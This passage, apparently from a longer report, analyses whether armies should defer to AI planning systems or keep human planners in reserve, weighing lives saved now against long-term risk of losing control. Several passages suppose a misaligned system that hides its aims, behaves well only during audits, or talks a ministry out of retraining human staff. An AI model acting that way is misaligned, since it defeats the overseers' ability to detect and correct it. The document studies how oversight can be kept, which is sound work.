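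Jackson and Pargetter are *actualists*, who judge an option by what would happen if the person took it, so they think Procrastinate ought to decline. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best thing he can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the dispute is about whether people's obligations depend partly on how they would freely act.

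The army's choice has the same structure. It can do without the AI and save nobody, adopt it and stop at 700 for a gain of 350 lives, or adopt it and slide to 1,000 for a loss of 300. A possibilist minister would adopt it, because the army could stop. An actualist minister would first ask how likely that is. If the chance of stopping is *q*, the expected gain is

350*q* − 300(1 − *q*) = 650*q* − 300

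which is positive only if *q* is above about 46 per cent. If the pressures towards further deference are as strong as some forecasts suggest, an army that expects to give in to them should not start.

Jackson and Pargetter discuss an odd consequence of actualism in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). Procrastinate ought to say no, and he also ought to say yes and then write, but he can't do both. Combining the two duties would produce an impossible one, so actualists have trouble with agglomeration too. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he said yes and wrote, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write, so he would no longer have a duty to say no.

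*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also separates how to evaluate options from which options to compare, and holds that the options to compare depend on the question. If the question is whether the army should buy the system, we compare buying with not buying, so the army's likely conduct afterwards matters. If the question is whether it should buy the system and stop at 700, we compare whole courses of action, and the answer is yes. A minister who has answered only the easier question of what the best course would be has not yet decided whether to buy.

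The standard complaint against actualism is that it excuses people because of their own faults. Professor Procrastinate escapes a duty by being lazy, and an army could refuse a system that would save lives by pointing to its own lack of discipline. The complaint has less force for an army, because the minister who buys the system is usually not the officer who will face the 701st decision. Even a possibilist accepts that other people's likely choices are part of a person's circumstances. A minister who will have left office has to forecast what her successors will do, as she would forecast the enemy's moves.

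Such a forecast gives a field commander no reason to override the AI tonight. If the army will end up fully dependent on the AI whatever she does, refusing its route only adds to the deaths. The forecast matters to whoever decides whether the army adopts the system and on what terms. That person can also change the forecast. Raising the chance of stopping at 700 from 40 to 60 per cent turns an expected loss of 40 lives into an expected gain of 90.

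## Weighing lives saved now against the long-term risk

A minister who can hold her army to a limit on deference still has to decide whether the limit is worth the lives that will be lost because of it. In the threshold example, she knew that reserving 300 decisions would prevent 800 deaths. A real minister could roughly estimate the lives lost but could only guess at what the limit might prevent.

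### The break-even calculation

Suppose the command adopts a reserve share of 10 per cent, so its staff make 100 of the year's 1,000 decisions without deferring to the AI. If each of those decisions leads to an average of 0.5 additional deaths, the reserve leads to 50 additional deaths a year.

In return, the reserve may make a later disaster less likely. The disaster might be a lost campaign after an enemy jams the network, or years of plans from a misaligned system that nobody can recognise as misaligned. Let *D* be the number of people the disaster would kill, and *x* the amount by which the reserve lowers its yearly chance. The reserve then saves *xD* lives a year in expectation, and it pays if

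*xD* > 50, or *x* > 50/*D*

For a disaster that would kill a million people, the reserve has to cut the yearly chance by more than 1 in 20,000. For one that would kill ten thousand, it has to cut the chance by more than 1 in 200.

These cuts are absolute reductions in probability. If the yearly chance of the million-death disaster is 1 in 1,000 without a reserve, the reserve has to remove a twentieth of that risk to save as many lives as it loses. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a reserve that removed the risk entirely would save only ten lives a year in expectation and lose 50.

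The 50 lives a year are the loss from only one command. If 100 commands around the world all had to keep reserves to prevent the same disaster, they would lose 5,000 lives a year. If that disaster would kill a million people, the reserves would have to cut its yearly chance by 0.5 percentage points to save as many lives on average as are lost.

### Which inputs drive the answer

In the starting case, the reserve exactly breaks even. The disaster would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the reserve removes 5 per cent of that chance. The table changes one input at a time.

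| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Net lives saved a year | Higher value | Net lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per deferral | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 2 | −150 |
| Reserve share | 10% | 5% | 25 | 30% | −100 |
| Deaths in the disaster | 1 million | 10,000 | −49.5 | 1 billion | 49,950 |
| Yearly chance without the reserve | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −49.5 | 1 in 100 | 450 |
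| Part of that chance the reserve removes | 5% | 0% | −50 | 50% | 450 |

The answer depends most on the three inputs that describe the disaster, because their plausible ranges are wide. Long trials could narrow the estimate of how many lives each deferral saves, but nobody can run a trial of the disaster. The table also uses the same effect for every size of reserve, although a larger reserve would probably remove more of the risk.

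Arguments about AI risk are mostly about how likely and how deadly a disaster would be. The last row deserves as much attention, because if it is zero, the other two don't matter. Planning 100 operations a year might not keep a staff competent, or the disaster might start in a company's data centre without involving any headquarters. In either case, the reserve would lead to 50 deaths a year without preventing the disaster.

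A jammed network is the easiest disaster to reason about. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that an enemy brings down the network during a major battle, and that an out-of-practice staff would then lose 10,000 people whom a practised staff might save. If the reserve prevents that loss one time in ten, it cuts the yearly chance of the loss by 1 in 200 and saves an expected 50 lives a year, the same number that are lost by keeping it. If it prevents the loss half the time, it saves an expected 250 lives a year. These figures are invented too, but an army could replace some of them with results from exercises in which it switches the system off.

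### Estimates of the long-term risk

For disasters without precedent, the only available figures are people's opinions. The most often quoted come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

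AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Only about 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws.

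The question sets no date, so turning the answers into a yearly chance requires guessing when the respondents expected the danger to come. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which might kill few people. Answers to such surveys also depend heavily on wording. In the same round, the researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their even-odds date for automating every occupation was 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with self-selection by respondents. The survey's lead researcher defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks people underrate it because of misunderstandings.

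Who answers can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when an audience at Harvard was asked a slightly altered version of the question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend an event about existential risk are not a random sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on 241 language models from 33 developers, but asking models does not avoid the problem, because they presumably learned from texts that quote the human surveys.

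Some people who work closely with the newest systems are more alarmed. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). They have seen more of these systems than most survey respondents, but their views are still personal judgments.

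The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.12 per cent.

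### The 2026 Delphi study

The most detailed recent estimates come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

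Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For misalignment it was about 17 per cent, falling to 9 per cent if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Even with those efforts, the estimate was at least 5 per cent for all 24. Of these risks, loss of human agency is the closest to the danger of cumulative deference, because it includes delegating key decisions to AI.

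These figures fit the break-even formula poorly. A fall of eight points over five years is about 1.6 points a year, more than 300 times the cut that a million-death disaster requires. But the study also counted harm as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something such as democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The precautions were also ones taken by the whole world, and the study described them so briefly that different experts probably imagined different ones.

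Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and those who worry most about a danger may be the most likely to volunteer for a study of it. Readers cannot add up the 24 figures to get an overall risk, because the risks overlap and the study did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The study is good evidence that specialists take these risks seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the risks are.

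Taken at face value, even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent could justify a reserve. Spread over 75 years, it is a risk of about 1 in 60,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, that would mean about 128,000 expected deaths a year, so a reserve that lost 50 lives a year would save as many as it lost if it removed about 1/2,600 of the risk. At the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent, it would need to remove only about 1/430,000.

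So the two groups could disagree by a factor of 170 and still both favour the reserve, if officers' practice at planning relief columns makes an existential catastrophe any less likely. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on such risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate even decisions about whom to kill in war to AI, which he sees as part of a wider transfer of power to it. But none of these surveys included a question about how much of the danger comes from armies that defer to AI, or how much a reserve of human planners would reduce it.

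### The value of keeping a choice open

The chance that better evidence will arrive gives a minister an extra reason to avoid steps she cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out this reasoning for choices such as whether to develop wild land. The OECD calls the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, meaning the value of what a decision-maker can learn by delaying an irreversible step whose outcome is uncertain.

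Suppose the minister can either close the army's planning branch for good today or keep it, with its reserve, for another year, which would lead to 50 extra deaths. During that year an audit will show whether the AI has a hidden defect. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it has none, in which case closing the branch saves 500 lives over the ten years after the audit year. If it does have one, closing the branch leads to 3,000 extra deaths.

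- Closing it now saves 50 lives this year. After that it saves 500 with a 90 per cent chance and loses 3,000 with a 10 per cent chance, an average gain of 150. The total is 200.
- Keeping it for ever is the baseline, with a total of 0.
- Keeping it for a year and then closing it only if the audit finds nothing saves 500 lives with a 90 per cent chance and loses none otherwise. The total is 450.

A minister who compared only the first two options would close the branch today. Waiting is better by 250 lives, because it lets her avoid closing the branch in the one case in ten where that would be a disaster.

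Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let *A* be what happens after this year if she closes the branch and *B* what happens if she keeps it, with E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term, here 450, is the average result if she chooses after learning which option is better. The second, here 150, is the result if she has to choose based on present averages. The option value is the difference, 300 lives. It can never be negative, because picking the better option in each case does at least as well on average as picking the same option every time.

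Even when the option value is positive, she should sometimes act now. If more than 300 people would die because she kept the branch for another year, she should close it today. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's similar point that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action but does not rule it out.

The option value is zero if she would learn nothing during the year, for example because the system could recognise the audit and behave well during it. It is also zero if she would close the branch whatever the auditors found, for example because even a defective system would plan better than her staff. And it is zero if she cannot wait, perhaps because the last instructors retire this month.

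Sometimes people can learn what a step would bring only by taking it. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, nobody knows whether there is enough oil under the sea off California until somebody drills, which strengthens the case for a small amount of drilling. An army likewise learns how well the AI plans partly by following it. But a command with a 10 per cent reserve still follows the AI 900 times a year, so it loses little of this knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann also think that people usually learn what harm a development would do from separate research, such as biologists' studies of the medicinal properties of local plants. Audits of a planning system are mostly separate research of this kind, since auditors can examine the system without the army closing its planning branch.

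The basic result covers all-or-nothing choices, but an army can choose any reserve share from none to all. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution applies more widely than economists have generally recognised, except when people are very reluctant to accept a worse result in one period for a better one in another. A government that finds any rise in this year's deaths almost intolerable may fall under this exception, so it cannot assume that the prospect of learning more favours a larger reserve.

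The OECD points out that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, and deaths under the reserve are. Those deaths count in full as a cost of the reserve, but they do not create an option value in favor of abolishing it now, because the army can still do so next year.

### What would make a loss of control permanent

The example assumed that the minister could never reopen the planning branch, but a real army could try to train new planners. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as the loss of humanity's influence over the long-term course of civilisation together with every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of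 permanent disempowerment, and they want separate evidence for each step from delegation to an irreversible loss.

By this standard, an army that cannot plan without AI has suffered a recoverable loss if it has ten peaceful years to train new planners. It could recall retired officers or borrow instructors from an ally. The loss becomes permanent when no such option remains, because the retired officers have died, the ally has also stopped teaching planning, and no government dares to spend ten years retraining when a rival would attack in the meantime. A misaligned system could also block recovery, for example by giving the ministry plausible reasons to reject every budget for a new staff college.

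Whether the loss of human control is permanent therefore depends heavily on how many armies become dependent on AI at once. If even one country keeps its human planners, all the others can learn from them. One command's break-even calculation leaves out this benefit, most of which goes to other countries.

The calculation also counts only deaths. A war could kill a million people and still leave the survivors free to rebuild, whereas a permanent loss of control might kill nobody at first but leave people living indefinitely under arrangements they cannot change. A minister may reasonably treat that loss as equivalent to some number of deaths, though nobody has a good way of choosing the number.

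### Known people and uncertain forecasts

To a commander with a column on the road, the long-term risk may seem a poor reason to get people killed. Her soldiers are identifiable people, and tonight she can follow the plan she believes is likelier to bring them home. The risk is of an event that has never happened, and forecasts of it differ by a factor of 170 depending on who is asked. An officer who sent a column into danger on evidence that weak about the enemy's position might face a court martial. Future people may also be better able to deal with the problem, because auditors may by then have tools for detecting hidden aims that make human planners unnecessary.

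The contrast between known people and forecasts is partly mistaken, because the 50 deaths are also a forecast. The figure is based on an estimate that following the AI saves half a life per decision, which a command might need years of trials to establish. Before the year begins, nobody knows which soldiers will die because of the reserve, and the victims of a later disaster will be particular people too.

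Uncertainty about the risk is not a reason to ignore it. Suppose the best guess for the yearly risk is 1 in 20,000, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of those two figures is about five times the best guess, so uncertainty should make a minister who counts expected deaths worry more.

The commander is right that the evidence differs in quality, since her army has records of how the AI's plans turned out but none of an AI catastrophe. This favours a reserve that protects against failures armies have already faced, such as jammed networks and bad data. Any protection it gives against rarer dangers is an added benefit. Auditors may eventually solve the problem, which is a reason to review the reserve every few years but a weak reason to abolish it before they do.

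### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the reserve saves as many lives on average as it loses when it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 160 million. If the minister also counts a trillion people who might otherwise be born over the next ten thousand years, the required cut falls to about 1 in 20 billion. When such small reductions in risk are enough, almost any sacrifice seems justified. She should reserve all 1,000 decisions, losing 500 lives a year, if that made extinction less likely by 1 in 16 million.

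Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it will give up any certain good for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Pascal's mugging shows what is wrong with such rules. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. The man does not believe him, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Hardly anyone thinks the man should hand it over.

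The simplest defence is to treat every chance below some level as zero, but many ignored chances can add up to a large one, as in Parfit's example of the nuclear engineers.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has strange results. A doctor who could save one person for certain would usually give that up for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten. She would probably give that up for a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks as good as the one before, but a long enough series ends with a tiny chance of saving a huge number of people. Anyone who rejects the last gamble has to refuse one of the earlier trades, and it is hard to say which.

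A minister can set a reserve without settling this debate. When the chance of eight billion deaths is as small as 1 in 160 million, she cannot tell whether the reserve lowers or raises it. Practised planners might notice a misaligned system in time, but tired staff might misread a warning that the software would have read correctly and start a nuclear war. Without evidence that one effect is larger, the number of lives at stake gives her no reason to choose either way.

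She can also cap the disaster at, for example, a million deaths and see whether the reserve is still worthwhile. Yearly chances of 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 are small, but people often act on such chances. Engineers commonly design large dams to withstand floods expected once in 10,000 years, and nobody considers this fanatical. In the jamming example, the reserve was worthwhile even with a disaster of only 10,000 deaths.

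### Losing to a rival that defers

An army that keeps a reserve may lose a war to one that does not. People living under a foreign conqueror have lost control of their future, and if the conqueror defers to its own AI, the reserve will not have kept people in charge of anything. This objection is harder to answer than the one about fanaticism because both it and the argument for the reserve rest on the value of human control.

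The break-even formula can include it. If the reserve raises the yearly chance of defeat by *y*, and defeat would cost *W* lives or their equivalent, then the reserve pays only if

*xD* > 50 + *yW*

If defeat would kill 100,000 people and the reserve raises the yearly chance of defeat by 1 in 1,000, the reserve leads to an average of 150 deaths a year instead of 50. To prevent as many deaths as it causes, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by about 1 in 6,700.

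*y* may not be positive. An army that can fight with its network down may be harder to beat, and a rival that depends completely on its software may collapse when someone jams it or feeds it false data. Ninety per cent of the command's decisions would still follow the AI. Defeat may also be easier to reverse than a permanent loss of human influence. Norway and France regained their independence within about five years of being occupied in 1940, though only because allied armies elsewhere could still fight.

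The replies are weakest for a small country next to a much larger, hostile one. It may have no operation to spare for practice, and it could lose its independence within days. Full deference may be right for such a country while an invasion lasts. But if every government sees itself that way, none will keep a reserve. The experts in the Delphi study ranked this kind of competitive pressure among the five most severe risks from AI.

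### The claims of those who pay for the reserve

A reserve can pass all these tests and still sacrifice some people's lives for the benefit of others. If the 100 reserved decisions are typical of the year's 1,000, the AI's plan would have saved three more lives than the human plan in each of 30 reserved decisions, and four fewer in each of 10. So 90 people die who would have lived under the AI's plans, and 40 live who would have died.

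Suppose that the net loss of 50 falls entirely on the 20,000 soldiers under the command, and that the reserve exactly breaks even by cutting the yearly chance of a million-death disaster by 1 in 20,000 in a country of 50 million. Each soldier's yearly risk of death rises by 1 in 400, while each citizen's falls by 1 in a million. Someone who cares only about totals will be indifferent, since there are 50 expected deaths on each side. Someone who thinks that each person has a complaint in proportion to the risk they are asked to run will side with the soldiers, because each soldier's stake is 2,500 times larger than each citizen's.

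Soldiers accept this kind of bargain as part of their profession, facing concentrated danger so that everyone else faces less. Armies also run live-fire exercises, which sometimes kill people, to prepare for later wars. Hospitals do something similar when they let trainee surgeons operate so that future patients will have surgeons, but a senior surgeon stands by to take over, and the patient can usually refuse. Medical trials are a worse comparison, because doctors are supposed to assign patients to treatments at random only if they are unsure which is better, whereas the command believes that the AI's plan is better.

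Strawser's principle allows a commander to expose soldiers to danger when doing so helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The relief column gains nothing from a worse route, so the extra danger is necessary only if the goal includes keeping the army able to plan in future. That seems a legitimate goal for an army, but its soldiers should know they are taking risks for it.

Consent would make a difference. A volunteer agrees to obey lawful orders and to face danger, but probably does not imagine that her commander will choose a plan he believes is worse. The army could explain the reserve to recruits before they sign. Consent would count for little from conscripts, or from recruits with no other job prospects.

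Soldiers may also have their own reasons to agree. Before anyone knows which columns will travel under reserved plans, every soldier faces both the risk of travelling under one and the risk of being cut off when the network fails. In the version of the jamming example where the reserve saves 250 lives a year and loses 50, it lowers each soldier's own risk if most of the people saved are soldiers. If the only benefit is a smaller chance of an AI catastrophe decades from now, soldiers are taking the risk mostly for strangers, and the army has a much stronger duty to ask them first.

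Fair rotation helps with a different complaint, that the army has singled out particular units to bear the risk. If the army spreads the reserved decisions over all its 500,000 soldiers, each faces an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year. The total number of deaths stays the same, so rotation does not answer someone who thinks the army should not reserve any decisions for humans. Fairness between units can also conflict with saving lives, because a unit's turn may come on a night when the AI's plan is much safer than the staff's.

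Neither remedy helps the hill farmers. They never enlisted, nobody can ask for their consent, and if they live in another country they may get no benefit from the army's future competence. The law already requires commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and giving a staff practice is probably not a good enough reason to choose the plan that endangers more of them. The army could confine the reserve to decisions where the staff's plan puts only soldiers at greater risk. But its planners would then get the least practice at operations among civilians, where a hidden aim that shifts deaths to uncounted people would do the most harm.

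## Rules and practices meant to keep human capacity without giving up the gains

Reserving some live decisions for human staff keeps them in practice, but it sends real columns out under worse plans than the AI's. A command can also have its officers write practice plans that nobody carries out, which takes working hours. Whether an army still needs to reserve live decisions depends on how much skill these practice plans preserve.

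### Planning in parallel

In parallel planning, officers write their own plan for an operation while the command carries out the AI's. They don't see the AI's plan until they have finished, and the system never receives theirs. If it did, developers might later train it on the officers' plans, and its plans would no longer be independent of theirs. A misaligned system might also learn which plans make officers object. Similarly, in many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately.

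Officers who plan in parallel keep their fallback capacity. They also get a regular chance to notice something odd in the AI's plans, which helps oversight. In the running example, the command that cut its planners from 40 to 12 has 12,000 officer-hours a year and uses 5,000 of them to check the AI's plans. Writing a plan by hand takes 40 hours, so the command could write 100 parallel plans a year with 4,000 of the remaining 7,000 hours.

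A sample of 100 parallel plans is enough to reveal a large bias. Suppose, as before, that the AI's plan puts villages in more danger than the staff's in 62 per cent of cases. The command would expect about 62 such cases, compared with 50 if there were no bias. That gap of 12 is more than twice the standard deviation of 5, so it would usually stand out. If the AI's plan were more dangerous in only 55 per cent of cases, the command would need about 400 parallel plans to detect the bias.

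Officers who know that nobody will use their plan may stop trying, and on a busy night the command will drop this planning before any other work. A commander also has a reason to stop keeping the plans, because they could embarrass her if the AI's route leads into an ambush that the staff's route would have avoided. An inspectorate outside the command could collect the plans and choose at random which operations they cover, so that the staff doesn't practise only on quiet ones.

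### Exercises without the AI

An exercise with the system switched off tests the planners, and it also shows whether the maps are up to date, who may order the switch to manual planning, and whether fuel depot staff will act on an order that did not come from the software.

The US Navy has already restored one skill that a machine had replaced. The Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in 2006, when satellite positioning seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It brought the lessons back in 2015, amid worries that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. A navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is far less accurate than GPS but good enough as a fallback to bring the ship home.

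The academy could easily restart its celestial navigation lessons after nine years because the stars had hardly moved, the old textbooks were still correct, and students could check their answers against GPS in seconds. Those conditions don't hold for planning, since vehicles, enemies and software change a great deal over such a period and no instrument shows the best route for a relief column. An army that drops its planning course may not be able to revive it from old textbooks.

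### What practice without responsibility leaves out

If practice off the battlefield kept a staff fully competent, most of the conflict between deferring to AI and keeping human capacity would disappear. The command could follow the AI in all 1,000 live decisions, save 500 lives a year and still have people who can plan.

Officers could use the time they spend practising to save lives in other ways. Suppose the command instead spent the same 4,000 hours checking the AI's plans, and that this raised the share of bad plans its officers catch from 40 to 45 per cent, with no more false alarms. They would catch five more of the year's 100 bad plans and save 20 lives. Choosing practice would then mean losing 20 lives a year, which is still fewer than the 50 lost with a 10 per cent reserve. In peacetime, or with a few more officers, practice would cost only money.

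Such practice would probably preserve much of this human capacity. Most officers spend most of their careers at peace, so armies have long relied on exercises to prepare people for decisions they have never made. Airlines rely on simulators even more. An experienced pilot can qualify on a new type of airliner almost entirely in a simulator before carrying passengers under the supervision of a training captain.

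Simulators cannot reproduce some of what officers face in war. The author of an exercise decides what the enemy does, while a real enemy deceives people in ways the author did not think of. If AI writes the scenarios, the staff will practise against the enemy the AI has modelled. Nobody dies in an exercise while an officer takes another hour to think, so she doesn't learn how she decides when people are dying. An officer who has overridden the AI only in exercises has also never had to defend a refusal to a superior who believes it will kill soldiers. Practice off the battlefield may therefore preserve the ability to plan better than the willingness to refuse, which oversight also requires. To measure these gaps, an army would have to compare officers trained on and off the battlefield.

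### A live reserve of easier decisions

Aviation guidance suggests a low-risk way to get some live practice. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors in flight data, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Passengers are on board during this practice, but the weather is good, a second pilot is watching, and the crew can turn the autopilot back on with one button.

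A command could likewise reserve low-stakes decisions. In the running example, 600 of the 1,000 decisions end the same way under either plan. If 90 of the 100 reserved decisions were of this kind and the other ten were typical, the reserve would lead to 5 additional deaths a year instead of 50. The table compares four ways of writing 100 plans by hand, each taking 4,000 hours.

| Kind of practice | Yearly deaths from following worse plans | What the officers find out afterwards |
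|---|---|---|
| Parallel planning | 0 | How the AI's plan went, but not how theirs would have gone |
| Exercises without the AI | 0 | How their plan did against an invented enemy |
| Live reserve, mostly low stakes | 5 | How their plan went where little could go wrong |
| Live reserve, typical decisions | 50 | How their plan went against a real enemy |

The drawback of leaving only low-stakes decisions to people is that they get little practice at hard ones. Casner and colleagues found that the airline pilots they tested could still handle the aircraft but had trouble navigating and recognising faults, so hand-flying in clear weather may exercise the skill that needs practice least. A staff that plans only supply runs through quiet country may be no better prepared to relieve a town under fire. The command also has to recognise low-stakes decisions in advance, which is difficult because an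 enemy may choose a quiet road for an ambush.

The AI could serve as a backup, like a second pilot. Once the staff had committed to a plan, the commander would open the AI's plan and switch to it if the staff had missed something dangerous. This would save lives, but if she switched whenever the two plans differed, the arrangement would amount to parallel planning.

### A minimum number of planners

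A staffing rule sets a minimum number of people who can plan or check plans, even if the software would allow fewer. In the running example, five officers could check all the AI's plans, so a minimum of 12 costs seven extra salaries, and keeping all 40 would cost 35. Without the network, the 12 could write 25 plans by hand in a month, or perhaps 50 if they worked double hours, but the command normally needs about 83. It should therefore base the minimum on which operations could not wait for the network to return.

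War on the Rocks argues for shrinking headquarters partly because they are targets. Some planners could work from a second site if they can still reach the commander when the network fails.

Requiring a minimum number of planning posts is not enough, because an army can fill them with people who never plan. A minimum in one command may also be too small to sustain a training course. If planners serve for six years, a staff of 12 needs two new ones a year, and a staff college will not run a course for two students. Ten commands with the same rule would send it 20, so an authority above the individual commands has to set the rule. A ministry under budget pressure can still quickly abolish it, or any of these other protections.

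### Decisions that only people may take

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of governments reserving a type of decision for people, and the one that gives up the least benefit from AI. In almost every year no such decision arises, so reserving it for people gives up nothing. No AI system has a record of deciding well about nuclear use, so nobody could show that following one leads to fewer deaths. A mistake could also kill millions and could not be reversed.

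The Lima statement binds neither country, and neither can inspect the other's command system to see whether it is keeping its word. The statement also concerns who decides, but a president with ten minutes to choose may depend on software that has already judged whether the missiles on the screen are real. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes in *The End of the Loop* (2026), addressed this problem too by barring agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with its associated guidance, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so the ban has probably lapsed.

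The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Reserving a class of decisions for people preserves their authority but does little for their skill if the decisions are rare, as those reserved for a president would be. Reserving more frequent decisions would give officers practice, but more people would die. A command that reserved every operation near a populated area might cover 200 decisions a year. If these were typical, 100 more people would die each year than if the AI decided. The toll might be lower if the AI were worse at protecting civilians,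 and finding out whether it is would be a better guide to what to reserve than any general principle about which decisions are too grave for a machine.

### Permissions that expire

A ministry can also delegate decisions for a limited period, so that convoy routing, for example, returns to officers after a year unless somebody renews the order. This addresses the ratchet, because someone has to give reasons for continuing. Renewal takes little paperwork, but if it were a month late, the command would plan about 83 operations without the AI and lose about 42 more lives. Anyone facing that prospect will sign, and the renewals will soon become automatic.

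Renewing permission to use an AI system would mean more if the staff first had to pass an exercise with the system off. If they fail, the ministry should have to pay for more planners and more practice before the next test. Withdrawing the AI would make no sense, because the staff who failed are the ones least able to manage without it.

American policy already includes some time limits. NSPM-11 requires a yearly review of the directive on autonomous weapons, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the first fixed revision cycle in the policy's history. But time limits can also speed adoption. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told approvers to issue interim or time-limited permissions for counter-drone equipment when tests suggest low or manageable risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*,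 commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

For counter-drone equipment this is reasonable, because soldiers die while they wait for it. A planning system that the command already uses presents the opposite problem, because no one can identify the people who die from a slow loss of competence. If officers must explain every refusal of the system's recommendations but no approvals, they will learn to approve them.

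### Changing who gets blamed

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that malpractice law would push doctors to defer to diagnostic software. They propose changing the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation in the diagnosis, even where the software does better alone. This would protect oversight and keep specialists in work. Patients and insurers would pay for the doctors, and some patients would suffer when a doctor wrongly overruled the software. The doctor's participation can also become a formality, as an officer's approval can.

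An army could similarly tell its inquiries to fault officers who approve an AI's plan without examining it, even when that plan was the better one, and to excuse officers who had reasons for overriding a plan, even when the override turned out badly. Suppose officers now reject 40 per cent of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones, which saves a net 70 lives a year. If the new rule led them to reject 20 per cent of the good plans and still 40 per cent of the bad ones, the result would be a net loss of 20 lives a year. So the protection should cover officers who record a specific fact, such as the scout's report about the collapsed track, but not those who record only a doubt.

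Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a legal argument that would move blame up the chain of command. The law of war requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on circumstances, including the time available. The group argues that an army cannot use a shortage of time as an excuse if it caused the shortage by choosing a fast AI-enabled method. In the running example, an officer with 18 minutes to check a plan could no longer be the only person at fault, because whoever chose to mount 10,000 operations with two reviewers would have to answer for the short review time. The argument would work best against deliberate haste and is harder to apply to an army that speeds up because its enemy has done so.

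### What American rules require

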